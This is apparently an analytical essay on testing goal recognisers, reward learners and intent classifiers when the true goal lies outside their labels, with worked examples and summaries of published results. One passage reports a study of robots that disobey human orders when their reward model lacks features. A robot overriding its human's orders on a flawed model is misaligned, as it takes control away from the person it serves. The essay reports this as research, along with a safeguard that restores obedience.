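The result of a deletion test depends heavily on which goal the tester deletes. The three-word example from Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi's landmark paper shows how much. An agent builds RED, BED or SAD from lettered blocks, which in this version all start on the table. Suppose it builds BED, but the list contains only RED and SAD. The 2010 method of Ramírez and Geffner, with $\beta = 1$ and equal priors, works out as follows:

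- The agent puts E on D. This is a necessary step for RED, but it would add four actions to a plan for SAD. RED gets a probability of 98%.
- The agent picks up B. This wastes two actions under either word, so RED stays at 98%.
- The agent puts B on E. The tower now spells BED, and RED is still at 98%.

If the agent builds SAD and the list contains only RED and BED, each action is as wasteful for spelling RED as for spelling BED, so the probabilities stay at 50%. The recogniser therefore looks suitably uncertain when SAD is missing and badly overconfident when BED or RED is. Its average confidence over the three deletions is 82%, which is not representative of any of them.

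A better test would follow these steps:

1. Run the recogniser twice on each sequence of actions, with two lists of the same length. One contains the true goal, and the other has an additional wrong candidate in its place. This provides the control that the WoRD experiment lacked. On a benchmark like GRAML's, it means 400 runs per environment instead of 200.

2. Delete each goal in turn and remove it from the training data as well. For GRAIL this only requires dropping one component, because it learns a separate policy for each goal. WoRD would need retraining. Anschel and Keren left a neural classifier out of both their tests because its outputs were fixed to the training goals. A tester could include such a classifier by retraining it without the goal. Deleting one output and rescaling the rest would be cheaper, but the network would still have learned from examples of the deleted goal.

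3. Group the results by how similar the deleted goal is to the nearest one left on the list. In navigation, a natural measure is how far an agent can travel before its path shows which of the two goals it is pursuing. In planning domains, the share of landmarks that the goals have in common would do. The added candidates should vary too, with some close to the agent's path and some far from it.

4. Report confidence over time, for instance after 10, 30, 50, 70 and 100% of the actions, with separate curves for the lists with and without the true goal. An average over all steps mixes early ambiguity with late overconfidence, and a figure for the final step comes too late for a robot that has to help along the way. At each point, it is worth giving the share of cases above several cut-offs, such as 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

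5. Calculate how well confidence separates the two kinds of list, for example with AUROC. A value near 50% means that no cut-off on confidence will reliably tell the robot when to ask, however cautious its average looks.

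## How to test reward learning when people want something the model cannot represent

In inverse reinforcement learning, the candidate goals are usually all the weightings of a few features, so a tester can't delete the true goal from a list but can get the same effect by removing a feature that the person cares about. Many evaluations instead give the learner every feature that matters.

### How evaluations close the loop

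In a typical simulation, the researchers choose a true reward by putting weights on the features that the learner already has. They then simulate a person who picks between trajectories by the same noisily rational rule that the learner assumes, and check how close the learner gets to the true reward. Because the learner's model includes both the true reward and the person's choice rule, errors can come only from too little data, from data that fit several weightings equally well, or from approximations in the computation.

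A recent example is *Asking Smarter Questions* by Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026). In one of its two simulated scenes, a robot arm carries a utensil past a stove, a person and an overhead rack. The robot has all four features that matter to the simulated person, plus some irrelevant ones. The person answers the robot's questions using the same choice rule as the robot. After five questions, the new method scored 13% higher than a standard one on held-out trajectories from the same collection as the training trajectories.

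The paper also includes a study with 12 real participants, but the researchers told them which four objectives to pursue, such as keeping a mug upright and away from a laptop. If a participant had cared about the arm's speed, any answer that reflected this would have counted as an error.

That is a fair test of the paper's question, which concerns features that the robot has but the person neglected while teaching. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) explain in *Robots That Know What to Ask* that if someone's demonstrations pass a laptop at varying distances, the person may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on something else. Demonstrations alone can't settle this, because if the person paid no attention to the laptop, every possible laptop weight makes the demonstrations equally likely. The robot can solve the problem by asking about the laptop, but only if the laptop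 is one of its features.

Theoretical papers state the closed loop as a formal assumption. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the learner choose the environments in which it watches an expert, so that the learned reward will work in others. It still assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum with unknown weights and that the expert acts optimally in every environment. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) calls its version of the assumption "preference realizability". It correctly notes that a wider class of rewards would only add an approximation error to the final bound, but the size of that error depends on what the features leave out, which a developer doesn't know.

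### A missing feature that the training data hide

In an invented example, a person wants a robot to carry cups along short, low paths. The true cost of a path is its length plus twice its height. The robot's model has no feature for height. Its cost is length + $w$ × laptop exposure, where $w$ is the weight the robot has to learn.

| Scene | Path | Length | Laptop exposure | Height | True cost |
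|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Training | 2 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| New | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| New | 4 | 4.5 | 0 | 3 | 10.5 |

In the training scene, the person prefers path 2. The robot's model gives path 1 a cost of 4 + 2$w$ and path 2 a cost of 6, so this choice fits the model only if $w$ is above 1. The robot concludes that the person wants to protect the laptop, and from then on it predicts the person's choice in this scene perfectly.

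The model can also match the strength of the preference. With $w = 2$, the model's costs for the two paths are 8 and 6, a difference of 2, which matches the true difference. If the person is noisily rational with $\beta = 1$, they choose path 2 about 88% of the time, and the model predicts the same rate, so more choices in this scene would not reveal that anything is missing.

In the new scene, the robot takes path 4 for any $w$ above 0.5. The true cost of path 4 is 10.5, compared with 6 for path 3. With $w = 2$, the model predicts that the person would choose path 4 in 82% of cases, but they would actually choose path 3 in 99%. In the training scene, the path nearer the laptop is also the higher one, so laptop exposure can stand in for height. The model fails in the new scene because the path nearer the laptop is the lower one there.

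### What each measure would report

Regret is the true cost of the robot's path minus the true cost of the best available path. The table compares regret with the error in the weights for two versions of the robot, one that ignores the laptop and one that has learned $w = 2$. The true weights on length and laptop exposure are 1 and 0.

| Laptop weight | Error in the weights | Regret in the training scene | Regret in the new scene |
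|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4.5 |

The error in the weights makes the first robot look perfect, although it takes the wrong path in the training scene. The error covers only the features the robot has, and the problem is a feature it lacks. Counting the missing height weight as zero would add 2 to the error in both rows and leave their order unchanged.

The second robot has lower regret in the training scene, although it has learned to fit the person's choice for the wrong reason. Regret in new scenes is the best of the three measures because it reflects what happens to the user, but one new scene is too few. The first robot gets the new scene right only because the lower path also happens to be shorter.

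Many papers rescale the true reward so that the best possible trajectory scores 1 and the worst scores 0. This makes scenes easier to average, but it hides how much reward is lost through a mistake. With only two paths per scene, both failures in the table would score 0, although one loses more than twice as much reward as the other.

A neural network has no weights that a tester can compare with the true ones, so researchers compare its outputs instead. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of states. The choice of states decided which of two networks looked better. The larger network was slightly closer to the true reward than the smaller one on the states in the training data (0.21 against 0.23), but further away on the states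 that a robot visited when it optimised the learned reward (0.71 against 0.60).

The regret figure also depends on which agent produces it. McKinney, Duan and colleagues point out in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that many studies report only the performance of the agent trained alongside the reward function. They show that a learned reward can fail when it is reused to train a new agent from scratch, so a tester should train a new agent and measure its regret.

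### What happens when features are missing

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) tests the effect of removing features in a simple simulation. At each step, a simulated person orders a robot to take one of 10 actions, but the robot can disobey. It estimates the person's weights from the orders so far and takes the action that looks best under that estimate. Because the person sometimes gives a poor order by mistake, a robot with the right features eventually earns more reward for the person than one that always obeys.

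When features were missing, the robot disobeyed more often than it should have, and it sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient than it was with the correct set, but it still ended up with the full advantage over always obeying.

An extreme case shows why missing features lead to disobedience. Suppose the robot can take ten actions and its reward model includes only one feature. Whatever the weight on that feature, the model ranks the action with either the highest or the lowest value of it as best. The robot will therefore refuse any order to take one of the other eight actions, however good that action is in other respects.

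Milli and colleagues use this effect to build a safeguard. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its only evidence. A robot that has the right features and uses the best-fitting weights would nearly always have obeyed. If the robot finds that it often would have disobeyed, it keeps obeying later orders. This safeguard improved results when features were missing and did not worsen long-run results when no features were missing.

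The simulation draws every feature independently at random, so no known feature can act as a proxy for a missing one. The missing features only make the person look erratic, which makes the simulation an easier case than the height example in this respect.

The feeding task in Tien and colleagues' study does allow such substitution. A simulated robot has to feed a person with a spoon, and a neural network learns the reward from comparisons between trajectories. When the network's inputs included everything the preferences depended on, the robot trained on the learned reward succeeded 97% of the time. When the researchers removed the information about the food, it succeeded 4% of the time, bringing the spoon to the mouth but spilling the food. The network had put extra weight on the distance to the mouth, and on a joint angle and two motor commands that were unrelated to the preferences.

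A robot trained directly on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the hidden information was needed only for learning what the task was. The size of the gap depends on the setup, though, since success on the same task was only 60% in the paper's main experiment, even with every relevant feature visible.

#### Corrections in words

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) starts with a robot whose features are deliberately wrong and lets a person repair them. If the person types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add a feature for distance to the laptop, widen it to cover all electronics, and remove features that don't matter. In seven simple navigation scenarios, this method, FLEX, scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the rescaled reward, compared with 0.59 to 1.00 for a method that could only add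 features.

The tests with a robot arm are a good model for other evaluations. Each test has five stages with different objects on the table. The researchers tested the features from each stage on all five stages, including later ones. FLEX did well across the stages after one or two corrections, while the other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features.

But the researchers chose the preference for each task, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and the study's 12 participants corrected the robot until it followed that preference. A language model can guess preferences like that from common sense. The researchers say the approach breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences, so scores would probably be lower if participants expressed their own wishes.

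#### Criteria that belong to one user

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models for text, which score a language model's answers. It has 2,830 questions, each with criteria specific to the user who asked it. A language model wrote two answers to each question, one that meets the criteria and one that avoids them, and the reward model should score the first higher. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, did so for 72 to 76% of questions, depending on the topic, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

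In the main results, the models saw neither the user's criteria nor the user's history, so they had nothing to personalise with. The paper nevertheless presents their scores as a failure to personalise. The scores mostly show how often general quality and the user's criteria favour the same answer. Human raters found the rejected answers somewhat less helpful (about 4.4 out of 5, against 4.9), which gave the models a clue. As in the height problem, general quality stands in for what the user wants.

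Giving the models the user's raw history lowered their accuracy. When a separate model first turned the history into a list of likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often rose above its original level.

The researchers also used six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, then compared the models' ranking on this task with their ranking on the benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.09 for each of two older data sets. A correlation of 0.26 across only six models is too weak to support the paper's claim that the benchmark faithfully predicts performance in use.

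### When the mistake is about the person

Even when its features are complete, a learner can go wrong by misunderstanding how the person chose. The simplest such mistake is using the wrong rationality parameter, $\beta$. Milli and colleagues prove that if a robot uses the best-fitting weights, a wrong $\beta$ multiplies them all by the same factor and so never changes what the robot does. (Their $\beta$ scale is reversed, so zero means perfect choice.) A wrong $\beta$ can change what a robot does if it averages over all plausible weights.

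Mistakes about the person's options can do more harm. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

The researchers simulated this in four 20-by-20 grids with patches of lava, where a person demonstrates a route to a goal. The robot always gave the true reward some prior probability. They generated six random cases per grid, or 24 in total, for each kind of mistake about the available routes. Regret is measured relative to a robot that knows the person's real options, so it can be negative.

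| Could the person choose the best route? | Routes the robot assumes the person had | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the real ones | 0.04 |
| Yes | All the real ones and others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the real ones and others | −0.001 |
| No | All the real ones and others | 0.23 |
| No | Some of the real ones and others | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most of these mistakes didn't matter. In the last row, one case with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of the mean. The regret in that row comes from cases where the person picks the best of several bad routes, but that route is the worst of those the robot considers. The robot then infers the opposite of the truth, for example that the person likes lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few.

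Telling the robot what the person could have done corrects this kind of mistake, because the true reward is already among the robot's hypotheses. It would not help the cup-carrying robot, which already knows that both paths were available. The person also chose correctly between them.

### Whether a richer reward model solves the problem

A neural network can represent more rewards than a weighted sum of a few features, because it can combine its inputs in ways that no designer thought of, but it can't use an input that it doesn't receive. The network in the feeding task had 192 units in its two hidden layers, and it still couldn't learn to value food that wasn't in its input.

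Suppose the cup-carrying robot also gets height as an input, so that its cost is length + $a$ × laptop exposure + $b$ × height. The person's choice of path 2 now shows only that $a + b$ is greater than 1. The true weights ($a = 0$, $b = 2$) satisfy this, but so do $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, which lead the robot to path 4 as before. Even knowing the exact strength of the preference would establish only that $a + b = 2$. The richer model can represent the true weights, but the training scene doesn't provide enough information to identify them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies this kind of ambiguity in general and concludes that neither ambiguity nor misspecification can realistically be eliminated, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

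More data can help, but Tien and colleagues found that it may take a great deal. Their networks had all the relevant information as input, and the comparisons contained no mistakes. The table shows how often the resulting robots succeeded:

| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 | 52,326 | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% |
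| Scratching an itch | 0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97% |

With the most data, the networks predicted 93 to 98% of held-out comparisons correctly, so an evaluation based on prediction alone would have passed all three. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front during training. The network learned to favor moving further in that direction, so the robot moved the spoon behind the person's head.

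The 52,326 comparisons are also less varied than their number suggests, because they are all the possible pairs of just 324 trajectories. If two features always occur together in those trajectories, comparing more pairs of them can't separate the two features.

Irrelevant inputs did little harm in the simulation by Milli and colleagues, but Tien and colleagues found that performance on the reaching task fell almost steadily as they added more. The results probably differ because the simulation draws its features independently, whereas a moving arm's speed and joint angles are correlated with success. Adding features as a precaution is therefore safe only if the data are varied enough to show which ones are irrelevant.

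Bobu and colleagues warn that a model allowed to grow as new data arrive can overfit to the most recent observations. Larger models are not always better either. In Ma and colleagues' benchmark, a reward model with 20 billion parameters did worse on every topic than one with 7 billion from the same family.

A richer model is still worth having, because the robot can't learn the person's wish from any amount of data unless height is an input. With height included, a few well-chosen comparisons would be enough, so the evaluation has to check whether the robot gets them.

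### A protocol for reward learning

The first step is to train the learner twice on the same choices, once with a feature and once with it held out, and to report regret in both the training scenes and the new ones. The run with the feature is an essential control. If both versions take path 4, the training data are at fault, and the missing feature may not be. Holding out each feature in turn is useful because the damage depends on whether another feature can stand in for it.

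This only covers features the tester has thought of, so the next step is to ask people. Participants should say how they want the task done before they learn what the robot can represent. Someone who did not design the features can then mark which of these wishes the features can express. The share of wishes the features can't express is an estimate of how common out-of-set goals are, which the tester needs to calculate a mixed score. Because a real person has no written cost function, the participants have to judge the result, for instance by choosing between the robot's path and several alternatives. A dozen participants, as in the robot studies from 2026, is too few to find unusual wishes. If one person in ten has a certain wish, there is a 28% chance that nobody in a group of 12 has it.

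The new scenes should change which features occur together. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes the video game CoinRun, in which the coin is always on the right, so agents can learn to run right instead of getting the coin. More levels with the coin on the right would not expose this mistake. For the cup-carrying robot, the tester would need some scenes where paths near the laptop are high, some where they are low, and some where height is unrelated to distance from the laptop, and would need to measure regret separately for each type.

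It also helps to include pairs of options that are identical on every feature the learner has. Two paths might both have length 5 and no laptop exposure, but heights 1 and 3. The robot's model predicts an even split for any $w$ and any $\beta$, and so does a neural network that receives only length and laptop exposure. The person in the example would choose the lower path 98% of the time. If the tester shows both paths side by side and varies which one is on the left, a consistent preference can't come from noise or from the person overlooking an option, so something that matters to the person must be missing from the model's inputs.

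## How to test intent classifiers with requests outside their labels

To test an intent classifier on out-of-scope requests, an evaluator has to write sentences that fit none of its labels, take them from existing data or collect them from users. The source matters because the same classifier can reject nearly all out-of-scope requests of one kind and miss most of another.

### CLINC150 and its three baselines

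Before Larson and colleagues published CLINC150 in 2019, researchers tested whether classifiers could reject unsupported requests by using sentences from other datasets or from classes they had left out of training. Larson and colleagues objected that such outliers come from a few coherent classes that differ substantially from the supported ones. Real users who only partly know what an assistant can do will ask for many different things, often in the same style as a supported request.

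Crowd workers first wrote what they would say to an AI assistant about various topics, and their answers were grouped into 150 intents. Workers then rephrased requests or responded to scenarios until each intent had 100 requests for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing, which made 22,500 across all intents. Each worker's in-scope requests all went into the same set, so a classifier could not score well by recognising one person's phrasing.

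Some of the 1,200 out-of-scope requests were mistakes, where a worker tried to write a request for one of the 150 intents but the result matched none of them. The rest came from prompts on topics from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, with at most four requests per prompt to keep the requests varied.

Only about 69% of the requests written for these prompts were out-of-scope. With 150 intents covering everything from bank transfers to jokes, writers can easily ask for something supported without meaning to. Someone who knows all the intents has to check every request, and getting 1,000 usable requests means writing about 1,450. Without this check, even a perfect classifier would have a measured recall of only about 69% on these requests.

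Larson and colleagues tested an extra label, a probability threshold and a two-stage method, which first decides whether a request is in scope and then chooses an intent. These are the results for BERT:

| Method | Out-of-scope training examples | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra label | 100 | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Threshold | none | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Extra label | 250 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
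| Two stages, with fewer in-scope examples | 250 | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Two stages, with Wikipedia sentences added | 250 | 96.0% | 40.4% |

A classifier that had nearly solved the closed task still accepted about half of the requests it should have rejected. More out-of-scope training data helped, but the best recall was only 66%. The chatbot platform Rasa achieved this with an extra label and 250 out-of-scope examples, but its in-scope accuracy was only 90.9%. The two-stage versions of BERT did worse on both measures than the extra-label version trained on the same 250 examples.

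Recall also depended on the amount of in-scope training data. When the researchers halved it, Rasa's recall with the extra label rose from 45% to 55%, probably because out-of-scope examples then made up a larger share of the training data. With a threshold, its recall fell from 31% to 1%. An evaluator comparing two classifiers should therefore train both on the same in-scope and out-of-scope examples.

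Newer systems do much better on CLINC150. In *Agentic Clustering* (2026), for example, a language model rejected 891 of the 1,000 out-of-scope test requests and wrongly rejected 96 of the 4,500 in-scope ones.

### Hiding some of the intents

Most intent datasets still lack out-of-scope requests, so testers often create them by hiding some of the intents. The tester keeps a random 25, 50 or 75% of the intents, trains the classifier only on those, and counts test requests for the hidden intents as out-of-scope. *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary* (2020) used these three levels, and later papers have kept them. The protocol requires no new data, works with any labelled dataset and is easy to repeat with a different random choice of intents.

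The three levels are not directly comparable, because the number of labels, the amount of training data and the mix of test requests all change together. Zawbaa, Rashwan and colleagues (2024) publish the counts for the 25% level in *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification*. On CLINC150 they keep 38 intents, which leaves 1,140 in-scope test requests. The test also includes 3,360 requests for hidden intents and all 1,200 original out-of-scope requests, so 80% of it is out-of-scope, and a system that rejected everything would be right 80% of the time. By the same arithmetic, both figures are about 61% when half the intents remain and 41% when three quarters do.

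This can also affect comparisons between methods. *Multi-Granularity Open Intent Classification via Adaptive Granular-Ball Decision Boundary* (2024) reports that its method outperforms two older methods by a wider margin when fewer intents are known, and attributes the wider margin to the larger number of unknown intents in the test. The advantage may therefore depend on a mix of known and unknown intents that few deployed assistants would face.

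Combining hidden intents with other out-of-scope requests also makes recall harder to interpret. Zawbaa and colleagues add CLINC150's 1,200 out-of-scope requests to the BANKING77 test too, alongside 2,320 requests for hidden banking intents. A detector that caught all the CLINC150 requests and half of the banking ones would have a combined recall of 67%, which doesn't show how well it did on either group.

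Hidden intents can also leak into the training data. Zawbaa and colleagues adapt one of their text encoders to requests from CLINC150 without using the labels. If those include requests for hidden intents, the encoder has already trained on them. A strict test would remove them from the unlabelled data too.

The main limitation of hiding intents is that somebody has already thought of each one, as with deleting a goal in plan recognition. The protocol simulates an assistant that launches with fewer features than planned, but not requests that nobody planned for. During the Covid-19 lockdowns, for example, customers of a mattress shop asked its chatbot how the shop could deliver. *HINT3* (Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2020) tested four chatbot platforms, and all four classified this as a request to check a delivery postcode. The shop had no label for lockdown questions, so no tester could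 have created this case by hiding one.

### Near and distant requests

An out-of-scope request is *near* if it belongs to the same domain as the supported ones and *distant* if it doesn't. For a banking assistant that can't freeze accounts, a request to freeze one is near and a question about a television show is distant. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) checked 100 of CLINC150's out-of-scope requests and found that only four were related to banking and none to credit cards. Requests that are distant for a banking assistant can be near for an assistant that supports all 150 intents. For example, "create a contact labeled mom" resembles the supported request to text mom.

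Zhang and colleagues tested classifiers on both similar and distant out-of-scope requests. For the similar ones, they hid five of the 15 intents in each of two CLINC150 domains, banking and credit cards, choosing intents that resembled the ten they kept. They also hid 27 of the 77 intents in BANKING77. For the distant ones, they used CLINC150's own out-of-scope requests. The table shows the results for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT and generally the best of the five models they tested, with only five training examples per intent.

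| Labels | In-scope accuracy, near test | In-scope accuracy, distant test | Recall, near | Recall, distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking (10) | 83.8% | 83.8% | 78.4% | 97.0% |
| Credit cards (10) | 64.5% | 81.2% | 86.8% | 96.7% |
| BANKING77 (50) | 43.0% | 62.1% | 83.1% | 93.9% |

In-scope accuracy differs between the two tests because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each. On credit cards, the threshold that rejected 87% of near requests also rejected many supported ones. A deployed assistant has only one threshold, so the cleanest comparison is the banking row, where in-scope accuracy is the same in both tests. There, the model missed 22% of near requests and 3% of distant ones.

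The paper also reports precision, the share of rejections that were right. In the banking test, precision was 79% for near requests and 93% for distant ones. Most of that gap exists because the test had 350 near requests and 1,000 distant ones. With only 350 distant requests, precision for them would have been about 82%.

Shared words don't fully explain the errors on near requests. The researchers took a question about when a water bill was due and masked the words that such questions most often share with questions about the amount of a bill. The model still classified it as a question about the amount, with 84% confidence.

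Qian and colleagues found the opposite order for their extra-label classifier, which caught only a third of distant requests but 93% of near ones. This happened because they had hidden some intents and trained the extra label on examples of them. The near test requests were therefore new wordings of familiar topics, and the extra label had in effect become one more listed intent.

Out-of-scope requests that are close to the labels are therefore harder to detect mainly when the classifier has never trained on similar ones. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), which uses a language model's internal activity to identify out-of-scope inputs, also finds near ones substantially harder to detect. An evaluation should state how close its out-of-scope requests are to the labels and whether the training data covered their topics.

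### How often real requests fall outside the labels

The best public evidence comes from HINT3. Arora and colleagues collected the first message from each user of three live chatbots over 15 days, and people labelled the messages by hand. The last column shows the accuracy of a BERT classifier that rejected almost nothing.

| Chatbot | Labels | In-scope messages | Out-of-scope messages | Out-of-scope share | BERT's in-scope accuracy |
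|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress (mattresses) | 21 | 231 | 166 | 42% | 73.5% |
| Curekart (fitness supplements) | 28 | 452 | 539 | 54% | 83.6% |
| Powerplay11 (online gaming) | 59 | 275 | 708 | 72% | 58.5% |

These shares are far higher than the 18% in CLINC150's test set. On Powerplay11, a chatbot that rejected every message would have been right 72% of the time, and Arora and colleagues reported that the best accuracy on all three datasets was in the low 70s.

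In-scope accuracy was also much lower than the roughly 96% that BERT reached on CLINC150. This may be due to the small training sets rather than the use of real messages, since they had only about 8 to 21 examples per label, compared with 100 in CLINC150.

The shares probably overstate how often people had a goal that wasn't on the list. The annotators marked every message in a non-Latin script or a mixture of languages as out-of-scope, even if it asked for something the chatbot supported. First messages may also be unusual, because the user hasn't yet learned what the chatbot can do.

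A more recent deployment points to a much lower share. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, annotated 6,492 real utterances from a system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. One version of their detector caught 69.8% of out-of-scope requests, and 50.8% of its rejections were right. For every 100 out-of-scope requests, it therefore caught about 70 and wrongly rejected about 68 in-scope ones. It handled 85.6% of in-scope requests correctly, so those 68 can be at most 14.4% of the in-scope requests. That means at least 470 in-scope requests for every 100 out-of-scope ones, or an out-of-scope share of at most 18%. (This assumes that a wrong rejection counts as an error in the in-scope accuracy.)

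The difference between 18% and 72% is large enough to change which system looks better. On Powerplay11, Zaera and colleagues compared their method with a 2024 method that had higher recall (95% against 75%) but lower in-scope accuracy (41% against 56%). At those rates, the older method gives more correct responses overall only if more than 42% of messages are out of scope.

Published figures also differ in what they count. *Multi-View Zero-Shot Open Intent Induction from Dialogues* (2023) reports that 63% of utterances in the banking dialogues it analysed matched no intent, but describes these as everyday conversation unrelated to banking. If a customer says hello and then asks for a balance, half of what they said has no label, but their only request is in scope.

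Better data are scarce because companies rarely release them. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) relied mainly on public benchmarks because production logs are confidential and generally unavailable. As recently as October 2026, *The Hidden States Cookbook* (2026) used BANKING77 as a stand-in for requests about manufacturing procurement because its industry partner couldn't share customer conversations.

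A company's log of rejected requests is a poor substitute for a random sample of its traffic. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (2026) examined six months of such logs from a health assistant on a smartwatch. Besides requests for unsupported functions, they contained ambiguous requests, transcription errors, accidental activations and supported requests that the assistant had failed to understand. Counting every rejected request as out-of-scope would overstate the share of out-of-scope requests. The log would also omit the cases an evaluator most needs to find, which are out-of-scope requests that the assistant mistook for supported ones.

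### Wrong labels and unclear limits

A classifier can lose points for correct answers because some test requests are mislabeled. *Agentic Clustering* found that CLINC150 labels "give me the weather forecast for today" as out-of-scope, although weather is one of its intents. Three requests about a lost school report card have the label for reporting a lost bank card.

Ying and Thomas (2022), in *Label Errors in BANKING77*, estimate that 14% of that dataset's 10,003 training requests may have the wrong label. One automatic method flagged requests for which a classifier confidently predicted a different label, and another flagged nearly identical requests with different labels. Together the methods flagged 1,428 requests, but both flagged only 127 of them, so the 14% is a rough estimate. Removing all the flagged requests raised a classifier's accuracy from 88% to 92%. Part of that gain probably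 comes from an easier test, since the removal also took difficult requests out of the test data.

Many of these cases are overlapping labels. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020), the paper that introduced BANKING77, acknowledges the overlap. Overlap is especially damaging when a tester hides intents. BANKING77 has one label for "How long will it take for me to get my card?" and another for "Can you tell me how long it takes for a new card to come?" In their near test, Zhang and colleagues hid the second label but kept the first. A classifier that gives the second question the remaining label counts as wrong, although the customer would get a useful answer. Pairs like this may explain some of the difficulty of near requests in BANKING77.

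A request can also fit two labels. Qian and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to talk to an agent about a retirement account, where the assistant has one label for agents and another for retirement accounts. The classifier may split its probability between the two, so a threshold on the highest probability could reject a request that the assistant supports.

Careful annotators can disagree about what "supported" means. For HINT3, agreement between annotators was between 73 and 80%, which Arora and colleagues attribute largely to unclear definitions of the intents. In *Agentic Clustering*, a language model writes the category descriptions, and it described one category as asking why an account is blocked. The classifier then rejected "how can i unfreeze my bank account". This was correct under the description but wrong under CLINC150, which counts the request as the same intent.

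The method can also create categories that cover requests the dataset treats as out-of-scope. In another run, it created categories for trivia and household advice, and assigned 711 of CLINC150's 1,000 out-of-scope requests to a category, compared with 109 in the run above. That would be the right result for an assistant that can answer trivia questions. An evaluator therefore has to define "supported" by what the product can do, which may differ from what an old benchmark's labels cover.

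The wording of the rejection option matters too. *Lost in the Fallback* (2026) tested models that choose from a set of categories with a fallback option. Switching between equivalent definitions of the fallback changed individual decisions but barely affected overall scores. Running the same requests with two or three wordings of the fallback would reveal this instability.

### Choices for the evaluator

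The tester first chooses where to get the out-of-scope requests. Requests written for the test give the tester control over topic and style, but experts need to check them. Hidden intents are the easiest source of requests similar to in-scope ones, provided that no remaining label means almost the same thing. Requests borrowed from another dataset take almost no effort to collect and are rarely in scope by accident, but they are usually very different from in-scope ones. Only live traffic contains unplanned requests in realistic proportions, and using it requires access, consent and a lot of labelling.

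It is usually best to combine a sample of live messages with requests written for the test. If 10% of live messages are out-of-scope, labelling a random sample of 1,000 messages estimates that share to within about two percentage points, but supplies only about 100 out-of-scope requests for measuring recall. The tester can use the sample to estimate the share and see what people ask for, then write more requests of each kind to measure recall precisely. The test doesn't need to match the live mix, because the tester can weight the results by the observed share.

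The tester must also decide whether the classifier may train on out-of-scope examples. This is realistic for an established product, whose developers can learn from past failures. A new product has no such examples, and the results from Qian and colleagues show that training on them may help little with unfamiliar topics. If the classifier does train on them, the tester should exclude some whole topics from the training data and report recall on those separately.

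It seems better to keep disputed requests as a separate group than to remove them, and to accept any answer that a reasonable annotator would give, including a clarifying question. Removing them makes the scores easier to interpret, but it also excludes ambiguous requests that real users will make. Messages in an unsupported language, transcription errors and accidental activations should each have their own group too, because they need different responses. For example, the assistant should ask the user to repeat a garbled request for a bank balance, but explain what it can do if it can't fulfil a request.

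## How to detect from behaviour that no listed goal fits

An assistant that receives a request in words can compare those words with its labels, but a robot watching a cook has only the cook's actions. Bayes' rule makes the probabilities of the listed goals sum to one, even when none of them explains the actions well. To notice an unlisted goal, the robot must therefore also measure how well the best listed goal explains the actions. Several methods do this, but all of them can confuse clumsy pursuit of a listed goal with pursuit of an unlisted one.

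### Treating low rationality as a warning

The rationality parameter $\beta$ usually describes the person, and a low value means that they act erratically. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use it to measure how well the robot's model fits the person's behaviour. If someone's walk looks random whichever known destination the robot assumes, their real destination may not be among the ones it knows.

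Their robot, a small quadcopter, keeps a joint probability distribution over $\beta$ and the person's destination, and updates it with every step. It considers about ten values of $\beta$ and gradually discounts old observations, so its confidence can fall partway through a walk. When $\beta$ is low, it predicts that the person could go almost anywhere and plans a more cautious path.

The researchers recorded 16 people walking in each of three settings and replayed the recordings to a simulated quadcopter. In one setting, people walked to two destinations on the quadcopter's list of goals and then back to the start, which was not on the list. The quadcopter that estimated $\beta$ kept about the same minimum distance from people as versions with $\beta$ fixed at 0.05 and at 10, but finished several seconds sooner. Estimating $\beta$ improved safety in another setting, where people walked around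 a coffee spill that was missing from the quadcopter's model.

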